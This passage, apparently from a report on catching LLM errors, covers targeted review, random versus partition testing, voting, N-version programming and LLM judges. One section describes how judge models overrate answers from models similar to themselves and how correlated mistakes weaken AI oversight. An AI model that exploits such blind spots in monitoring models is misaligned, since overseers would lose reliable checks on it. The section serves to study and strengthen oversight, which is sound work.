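Claims were also more likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported. In the largest of these models, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, and the risk was about 1.7 times as high after an unsupported claim. The pattern also held among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which suggests that it isn't only a result of difficult topics producing more false claims throughout an answer. A false claim is therefore a reason to check the next one more carefully, whatever the subject.

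This is a preprint from July 2026 with a single author, and nobody had checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand. The result on semantic entropy compares false claims with other false claims, but how well the measure works also depends on how it scores true ones. The title is misleading, since larger models were generally more accurate overall. On one test, web searches supported 75% of the claims made by a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 37% for the smallest model. The relative increase in errors from the start of an answer to the end did grow with model size.

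### Confidence in different subjects

A model's confidence may be more reliable in one subject than in another. Suppose a model puts 80% confidence in every answer, and is right 95% of the time in law and 65% of the time in chemistry. If it answers the same number of questions in each subject, it is calibrated overall, but it is overconfident in chemistry, where users most need a warning.

AA-Omniscience doesn't settle whether this happens. Its published domain scores are normalised, and they combine a model's knowledge with its readiness to decline. A net score of 10 in law could mean a model got 55% right and 45% wrong, or got 10% right and declined the rest. The second model would give far more warnings than the first. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each domain would show how willingness to decline differs between subjects, though measuring calibration would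 also require the model's confidence in each answer.

Farquhar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that warning signs don't always carry over from one kind of question to another. They trained a detector to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was right. The detector did worse on a different collection of questions from the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy, which needs no such training, outperformed the detector on both familiar and unfamiliar collections. A hospital that buys a detector trained on trivia should therefore test it on medical questions before trusting the answers it doesn't flag.

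## Checking the subjects where errors are expected

A company that gets 1,000 answers a day from an LLM may have an expert with time to check only 100. Targeted review means checking the 100 most likely to be wrong, instead of the first 100 or a random 100.

The argument for checking the subjects where errors are expected has three premises. Checkers have time for only some of the output. They can choose what to check before they know which answers are wrong. The risk of error differs between groups of answers that the checkers can tell apart. The first two hold in most workplaces, so the argument usually depends on the third, which Schneier and Sanders reject when the groups are topics.

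If checkers review a share s of all answers, and those answers have an error rate of r while the overall rate is R, then

share of all errors reviewed = s × r / R

If reviewers choose answers at random, the error rate among those answers (r) equals the overall error rate (R), so reviewing a tenth of the answers covers a tenth of the errors. Choosing answers from topics where errors are expected multiplies that share by r/R. System B gets 45.5% of questions wrong on its tenth topic and 5% wrong overall, so reviewing answers on that topic covers 9.1 times as many errors as reviewing the same number at random.

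| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors covered by reviewing the whole tenth topic | 10% | 91% | 10% |
| Errors covered by reviewing another whole topic | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Error rate after withdrawing the tenth topic from service | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |

These figures assume that the expert recognises every error. An expert who recognises 60% of errors would catch about 55% of B's errors by reviewing the tenth topic.

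Withdrawing a topic needs no reviewer, but it also removes right answers. System B answers 54 or 55 out of 100 questions on its bad topic correctly. If the topic is withdrawn, someone else has to answer all 100, and if that person gets 10% of them wrong, the overall error rate will be 1.45% instead of 0.5%. For Systems A and C, withdrawing a topic reduces errors only because they answer fewer questions.

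System B is an extreme case. When GPT-6-sol answered questions about six industries, its error rate was highest in metallurgy. If questions about each industry were equally common, reviewing every metallurgy answer would mean checking 17% of all answers and would cover 21% of the errors. Having the model stop answering metallurgy questions would lower the error rate from 17.5% to 16.7%. A company would gain little from organising its checks around differences of this size.

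The cost of an error matters as well as its probability. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, the checker spots a share d of errors, an uncaught error costs L, and the check takes t minutes, then

expected saving per minute = p × d × L / t

Suppose a checker spots 90% of errors. If a drug dose is wrong 0.5% of the time, an error costs $20,000 and a check takes five minutes, checking the dose saves $18 a minute on average. If a restaurant booking is wrong 20% of the time, an error costs $30 and a check takes one minute, checking the booking saves $5.40 a minute. The checker should start with the dose, although the booking is 40 times as likely to be wrong.

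### Partition testing and random testing

Software engineers have argued over a similar choice since the 1970s. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups, such as inputs that use a particular feature, and tests some from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the whole range. A 1978 textbook recommended random testing for a program's final tests, but a 1979 textbook called it probably the poorest method.

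Write θ for the program's overall failure rate, and suppose the tester runs n tests. The chance that random testing finds at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

In partition testing, let θ_i be the failure rate in group i and n_i the number of tests from that group. The chance is then

1 − (1 − θ_1)^n_1 × (1 − θ_2)^n_2 × … × (1 − θ_k)^n_k

The table shows both formulas applied to ten tests of System B. The last column gives the average number of errors found, which is the sum of n_i × θ_i.

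| Where the ten questions come from | Chance of finding at least one error | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| All topics at random | 40% | 0.5 |
| One from each topic | 48% | 0.5 |
| All from the tenth topic | 99.8% | 4.55 |
| All from one of the other topics | 5% | 0.05 |

For System A, every row would have the values 40% and 0.5. Even for System B, taking one question from each topic finds no more errors on average than choosing questions at random, though it makes finding none less likely. A reviewer who wants to catch as many errors as possible therefore gains nothing by spreading checks evenly over equally common topics, and would catch more by checking more questions from topics where errors are more common.

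*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) also concluded, from early simulations, that random testing may often be more cost-effective than partition testing. In one model, 32 random tests were as good as one test from each of 25 groups, even though the model's assumptions seem to favour partition testing. Each group had a 2% chance of failing almost always and a 98% chance of failing rarely. Random testing also spares the tester the work of defining the groups.

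Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they varied the model in many ways. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap widened when they made inputs from failure-prone groups rarer. In one such case, partition testing's chance of finding a failure rose from 68% to 71%, while random testing's fell from 58% to 48%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely, so a tester needs some idea of where that is.

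They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that are already suspect, such as code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code that a designer feels uneasy about. The equivalent for an LLM would be to check the types of question it has answered wrongly before, or that an experienced user distrusts it on.

A tester with no such suspicions can still divide up the tests safely by using groups of equal size and giving each the same number of tests. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, because the product of pass rates with a given average is largest when the rates are equal. Suppose a system passes every test in one group and 90% of the tests in another group of the same size. Two tests drawn at random from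 the whole set each pass 95% of the time, so both pass 90.25% of the time. If the tester instead draws one test from each group, both pass 90% of the time, so the tester is slightly more likely to see a failure.

Testing each subject equally can lower the chance of finding an error when the subjects differ in size. Suppose 90% of a firm's questions are about law, where a model gets 10% wrong, and 10% are about geography, where it gets none wrong. Ten random tests have a 61% chance of finding an error. Five tests from each subject have only a 41% chance, because half the tests go to a small subject without errors. Nine tests on law and one on geography bring the chance back to 61%.

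*On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extended Weyuker and Jeng's analysis and led to the rule of giving each group tests in proportion to its size. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) explains that this is the only allocation that can never do worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The paper calls the rule a conservative choice, not the best one, because a tester who knows where failures are likely can do better. The rule's improvement over random testing is usually small. In an experiment on programs with deliberately planted errors, a version of the rule beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

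Later work was more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) showed that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating failure rates as known, when in practice testers are uncertain about them.

### Guides other than the subject

The formula for targeted review works for any group of answers that a checker can recognise in advance. Earlier sections described several properties that may predict errors better than the subject does.

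| Guide | What a checker needs | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A measure of popularity, such as page views | Errors about well-known things |
| Predicted difficulty | A program trained on a model's past right and wrong answers | Errors caused by a demand the program doesn't measure |
| The model's confidence | Several answers to each question, or the token probabilities | Errors the model repeats consistently |
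| Automatically found weak groups | A large set of marked answers | Errors outside the groups, or new since the marking |

Rarity can be a strong guide to where errors occur. Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking switched on, failed to store or recall about 5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 21% of facts from rare ones. If a user's questions were split evenly between the two kinds, checking the rare half would cover about 82% of the failures. Checking GPT-6-sol's three worst industrial sectors out of six would also take half the effort but cover only 56% of the errors. This comparison somewhat overstates rarity's advantage over subject, because the Wikipedia figures compare the most popular fifth of pages with the least popular fifth and leave out the pages in between.

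Disagreement between a model's answers can help identify errors. When GPT-5 declined to answer questions after giving two inconsistent answers, it withheld about 40% of the answers it would otherwise have given, including about 68% of its errors. A company could send those answers to an expert instead of withholding them.

None of these guides would help with System A. System C gets the same questions wrong every time, so a list of its past errors would perfectly predict its errors on those questions in future.

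### Weak groups found automatically

Researchers use the term "slice" for a group of inputs on which a model does badly, and they call the search for such groups "slice discovery" or "slice finding". According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods relied on labels already attached to the data, so they could find a weakness only if somebody had recorded the relevant category. Later methods group similar examples automatically.

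Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, use this idea to write a weakness profile, a list of skills at which a model does badly. Their method starts from a benchmark and a record of which questions the model got right:

1. An LLM describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's particular content.
2. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
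3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups of similar skills, then splits those groups again, producing a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones.
4. An LLM writes a description of each group.
5. A statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy in a group is significantly below a chosen threshold. The group goes into the profile only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. Otherwise the search continues further down the tree.

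The last step prevents a misleadingly broad warning. If a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, the profile should list abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

On MATH, a benchmark containing only mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% when using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Its error rate was about twice as high on the trigonometry problems, a larger ratio than GPT-6-sol's between metallurgy and electric power.

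A checker also has to recognise new questions that belong to a weak group. Zeng and colleagues tested this by placing unseen questions in the tree according to the skills they required. Accuracy on the questions placed in weak groups was generally below the threshold, as intended. This was also true when the groups came from MATH and the new questions came from a separate collection of college mathematics.

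Some of the weaknesses may still be false alarms. The method tests many groups without correcting for their number. At a 5% significance level, testing 100 groups with no real weakness would produce about five false alarms. A group can also look weak because its answers were marked badly. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in one group of questions about sensitive communication. Many of those questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

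*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models get them wrong. It covers 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, and forms 25 groups from the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. To test the method, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the groups by how badly the omitted model did on each group.

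The measure of success was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Number of tasks | Random sample | Sample spread over benchmarks | Sample spread over Saban's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

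With 50 tasks, Saban's sample ordered about 90% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% for a random sample and 82% for a sample spread over the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, the sample spread over the benchmarks did just as well as Saban's. Saban's method may therefore suit a team that can mark only a few dozen answers.

Saban, the preprint's only author, works at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools. More than half of the entries in the table of models and tasks were missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average, so some groups may partly reflect gaps in the data. The groups are also harder to use for review than a weakness profile, because a checker can tell from reading a question that it involves trigonometry, but not which models would get it wrong.

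Other methods reduce the amount of labelling. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to choose which errors a person should label by group. On a task of recognising toxic comments, the method found several known groups with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the labels.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, search for failures by generating new questions, dividing a limited budget between unexplored areas and areas where the model has already failed. Each possible starting point for the next question gets the score

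share of failures so far + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has used that starting point, N is the same count for the branch of the search it belongs to, and β sets the weight on exploration. The same rule could guide a reviewer. Suppose β is 0.1, and a reviewer has checked 400 answers about tax and found 5% wrong, but has checked only four about pensions and found no errors. Tax scores 0.06 and pensions 0.12, so the reviewer should check pensions next, since four correct answers are very little evidence that a subject is safe.

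### When the guide is wrong or out of date

Reviewers can target a weak group only if they already know which one it is, and finding it takes checks. The stronger the clustering, the fewer checks are needed. Checking ten questions from each of System B's topics would reveal at least two errors in the bad topic about 98% of the time, with only about a 1% chance that any other topic would show as many. So 100 checks are enough to find the bad topic. For GPT-6-sol, telling metallurgy from electric power takes about 130 checks in each subject. The groups that take the most checks to find are also the ones that matter least for review.

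The weakest topic may also change. Huang and colleagues note that the distribution of errors shifts as models evolve. If an update moved System B's weakness from the tenth topic to the third, its overall error rate would still be 5%. But a reviewer who kept checking the tenth topic would cover 1% of the errors instead of 91%, while the same number of random checks would cover about 10%. If the company had already withdrawn the tenth topic, the update would raise the error rate on the remaining nine from 0.5% to 5.5%.

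Kim and colleagues saw the mix of errors shift after a much smaller change. Without filters, 260 of 500 TypeScript programs written by Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with the same kind of syntax error. The first set of filters cut that number to seven, but another kind of error rose from 23 programs to 51. The filters were worth having because many more programs were valid overall, but a checker who knew only the original pattern would have looked for the wrong kind of error.

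Developers also remove weaknesses on purpose. Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples generated to target the weaknesses they had found in it, and its accuracy on MATH improved 2.5 times as much as with examples aimed at mathematics in general. Such training would make an earlier weakness profile out of date.

Some guides to where errors are likely should last longer than others. A new model will probably still be weaker on obscure questions, because the same facts tend to be rare in different collections of training text. There is no similar reason to expect a list of one model's worst topics to hold for a new model, so a company should test the list again after every update.

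Targeted review can also make people careless about everything else. Suppose GPT-6-sol gives 100 answers in each of the six industrial sectors and makes 105 errors in total. If the engineers reading the answers normally notice 30% of the errors, about 74 get through. The company hires an expert who catches every error in metallurgy. If the engineers keep reading as before, 58 errors get through. If they assume the other five sectors are safe and stop checking them, 83 get through, which is worse than having no expert. With System B, the same carelessness would do much less harm, because the other nine topics contain only 9% of the errors.

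### Why some checks should stay random

A reviewer who checks only suspected answers never learns how often the others are wrong. Searching for errors also gives a poor estimate of how common they are. When Huang and colleagues started their search from MMLU questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the tests, because the search was designed to find failures. Hamlet and Taylor make the same point about software, arguing that only tests that resemble a program's ordinary use can justify confidence in its everyday performance.

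Random audits fill this gap. The company keeps its targeted review and also checks a small random sample of all the other answers. It can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each part by its share of the total:

overall error rate ≈ s × (error rate in the reviewed group) + (1 − s) × (error rate in the random sample)

If the expert finds that 46% of answers in the reviewed tenth are wrong, and 2% of a random sample of the rest are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.4%. Pooling all the checked answers would give a much higher figure because the reviewed tenth would be over-represented.

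An audit can also reveal that the weak group has moved. Suppose the company checks 50 random answers a week from System B's nine supposedly safe topics and investigates if it finds two or more errors. While the topics are safe, chance errors will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If an update moves the weakness into one of them, that rises to about 77%, so the company will probably notice within two weeks.

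The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the answers themselves, they will tend to pick ones that look odd and miss the fluent, plausible errors. A supervisor can also test the reviewers by slipping a few known errors into the answers from the safe subjects and counting how many the reviewers catch.

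## Asking again, voting and second models

Schneier and Sanders propose rewording a question several times and combining the answers. Unlike targeted review, this doesn't require some idea of where the errors are. It is a form of redundancy, which means using several runs, models or people on one question so that one can catch another's error.

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose a model answers a question three times, every answer is simply right or wrong, and each has an independent chance p of being wrong. Exactly two answers are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. Adding these gives

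chance that the vote is wrong = 3p² − 2p³

The table applies this formula to Systems A and B. System C gives the same answer every time, so its vote matches its first answer.

| System | One answer wrong | Vote of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.7% |
| B, nine good topics | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| B, bad topic | 45.5% | 43.3% |
| B, overall | 5% | 4.3% |
| C | 5% | 5% |

Voting helps B very little because nearly all its errors are in a topic where it is wrong almost half the time. Even with 101 answers to each question, the vote would be wrong on about 18% of questions in that topic. If B were wrong 60% of the time there, taking a vote of three answers would raise that to 65%.

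A and C spread their errors equally evenly across topics, but voting removes most of A's errors and none of C's. Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote corrects an error only if the answers vary and the right one is the most common, and an even spread of errors across topics doesn't guarantee either condition.

Changing the wording might help with C. If its errors depend on the exact text of a question, each new wording carries a separate 5% risk of error, and voting over three wordings would work as well as it does for A. But if C has learned a false date, it will probably give that date however the question is phrased. Calderon and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing made no significant difference to models' recall of facts, which suggests that many factual errors are of this kind.

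### Why separate programs fail together

Software engineers have studied redundancy since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each output. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, both would fail on only one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is too optimistic even if the programmers never communicate. Write r for the share of programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability r². Averaged over all inputs,

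P(both fail) = E[r²] = (E[r])² + Var(r)

E[r] is the average of r, and Var(r) is its variance across inputs. Independence would give (E[r])², so independence holds only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two identical coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

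The same formula applies to two runs of a model, with r as the error rate on a question. Two runs of System A are both wrong on 0.25% of questions. Two runs of System B are both wrong on about 2.1%, eight times as many, although its average error rate is the same. For System C, r is 1 on 5% of questions and 0 on the rest, so two runs are both wrong on 5%.

Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes 17. If more than half of programs fail on an input, adding versions to the vote makes failure on that input more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how common such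 inputs are.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before running on another million. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

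Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Students at different universities, who had never discussed the task, produced programs that failed on the same inputs.

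Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

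Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They could find no published failure rates for the six-program study. They added that a NASA-led group, using 20 programs developed by a method close to their critics' own, had also found that failures were not independent. A better process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had not shown that it made failures independent.

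The reply also contains evidence in favour of voting. The average program failed on 0.07% of tests and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 0.0001%, given the programs' individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this problem. They advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but never claimed that the method was useless. That evidence may be hard to get, since Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

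*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. Programs by different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

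Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. Voting helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared. The proportion with no failures rose only from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups of three.

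### Asking one model many times

For LLMs, the best-known version of repeated asking is self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for problems that require several steps of reasoning:

1. The model solves the problem several times, with sampling switched on so that its reasoning varies.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and ignores the reasoning.
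3. The most common final answer wins.

Voting relies on right lines of reasoning leading to the same answer and wrong ones leading to different answers, so the right answer can win without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors equally over seven wrong answers, each of those gets 10%, and the right answer will win a large enough vote. But if one wrong answer gets 40%, collecting more answers makes that one more likely to win.

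In an early test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). More attempts don't always improve accuracy, although the guide says they do. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of a set of hard science problems, because their most common answer was wrong.

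*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested self-consistency on more capable models, with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Each model answered every question five times. The table compares the vote with the first of those five answers and with a single answer from a separate experiment.

| Model | Single answer, separate experiment | First of five answers | Vote of five |
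|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% |

Many of GPT-5's errors did not recur on every run, although Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic, meaning that they do. The vote corrected 18 of the 28 errors in GPT-5's first set of answers. For four of the five leading models, however, the vote was barely more accurate than the single answers from the separate experiment. The first of the five answers may have been unusually poor, which would exaggerate the benefit of voting. Voting improved GPT-5's accuracy by somewhere between almost nothing and about two percentage points, and it cost five times as much as a single answer.

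*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that gains on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse. It recommends saving the method for difficult problems, but voting helps with a difficult problem only if the right answer is still the most common one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to identify such problems from a few attempts, using either the agreement between answers or the spread of the token probabilities, but neither worked. Averaging o4-mini's answers, as Hägele and colleagues did, has the same limit because it reduces variance but not bias.

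### Different models with similar mistakes

A second model could catch errors that the first repeats every time, provided that it goes wrong on different questions. If the two models' error rates on a question are r₁ and r₂, then

P(both wrong) = E[r₁] × E[r₂] + Cov(r₁, r₂)

The covariance, Cov(r₁, r₂), is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard, and negative if one tends to be strong where the other is weak. Suppose System B is paired with a similar system whose bad topic is different. Both will be wrong on about 0.05% of questions, compared with 2.1% for two runs of B and 0.25% if their errors were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that programs written by deliberately different methods could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. However, B and its partner would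 disagree on about 10% of questions, and someone would have to settle those.

Real models have much more similar weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
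|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain this, since they make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors.

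In a test on Colombian law, 15 models voting got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this to shared errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But weaker models' votes would lower the result even if their errors were less similar. A fairer test of voting would use models of roughly equal accuracy. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one.

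Voting between models can also work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can be a better guide to the right answer than a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. In its analysis, too, the benefit depends on how different the models' errors are.

### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one LLM to mark another's answers, because human markers are slow and expensive. The marks can be wrong even if the judge is the better model. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and a judge would get 80 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it will award 64 marks (55 + 9) instead of 60. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges on Helm overrated models less accurate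 than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects the right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA. It compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

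CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is about 0.46. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

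Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the relationship remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The study also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which is a problem for developers who hope to supervise stronger models with other models.

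More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments, the models chose correctly about 92% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

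To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would give as precise an average as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. Each added judge helps less than the one before. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also shows that correlated errors leave some uncertainty however large the panel. With a correlation of 0.56, no panel could be worth more than about 1.8 independent judges.

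The effective number does not measure how accurate a vote will be. The three leading models' vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, more than any vote by the small models alone. But on 300 safety pairs, their vote was right only 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%. A panel that mixed strong and weak judges was more independent, and its vote was more accurate on the safety pairs (71.3%) but less accurate on RewardBench (91.5%). Some of the shared errors on safety may be cases where the models agreed with each other but not with the human labellers.

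### A different method or a human reader

A less accurate checker can catch more errors if it is more often right on the questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A second model is 95% accurate but makes the same mistake on 30 of those 50 questions, so it can catch at most 20 of the errors. A clerk with a reference book is only 80% accurate, but equally accurate on every kind of question, so the clerk would catch about 40.

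| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Clerk | 40 | 10 | 190 |

The clerk catches twice as many errors but raises many more false alarms. Which checker is better depends on how serious an uncaught error is and how long it takes to settle a disagreement.

A method that works differently from an LLM can have the clerk's advantage without as many false alarms. A calculator does not become less reliable when a sum is unusual, and a database does not favour famous people over obscure ones among its entries. But each covers only some kinds of error:

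| Second check | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | Those that vary between runs | Those the model repeats |
| A different model | Those peculiar to the first model | Common misconceptions and facts that are rare in most training data |
| A calculator | Slips in arithmetic | A correct sum of the wrong numbers |
| A database | Wrong facts about things it lists | Facts that are missing or out of date |
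| A formal check, such as a proof that a program meets its specification | Any breach of the stated rules | Mistakes in the rules themselves |
| A human reader | Absurd answers and errors in the reader's own field | Plausible errors in unfamiliar fields |

A formal check could have caught the circle mistake in the coding agents' programs if the person who wrote the rules had defined the smallest circle correctly. For legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding, a method similar to the database, over polling more models. Grounding means giving a model the relevant source text to answer from. This adds information that all the models may lack, although the model can still misread the text.

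People are good at catching the kind of error that worried Schneier and Sanders most. Anyone can tell that cabbages don't eat goats, even if several models get this wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that people are much less reliable when an answer is fluent and the subject is hard. A database is probably the better check for an obscure date, and a careful reader is probably better for a business plan that contains a basic error about what money is.

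## What testing can prove and how to limit damage

Suppose a clinic plans to have an LLM answer patients' questions and will accept wrong answers to no more than 1% of them. Its staff try 300 questions, and the model gets every one right. Turning that result into a claim about patients takes an argument with several steps:

1. The 300 questions are a random sample of those that patients will ask.
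2. The person marking the answers would have noticed an error.
3. Patients will use the same system that the staff tested.
4. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would rarely get 300 questions in a row right.
5. The staff can therefore be fairly confident that patients will get wrong answers less than 1% of the time.

Only the fourth step relies on statistics. The others depend on how the staff chose the questions, who marked the answers and what happens to the system afterwards.

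### The rule of three

If a system's error rate is p, the chance that n answers contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is 4.9%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and it gives a limit with 95% confidence. That means the test would pass a system with an error rate of 1% or more at most about one time in twenty. The rule applies only when the staff find no errors. With one error, they need 473 questions to support the same claim. They also have to fix the number of questions in advance, since someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

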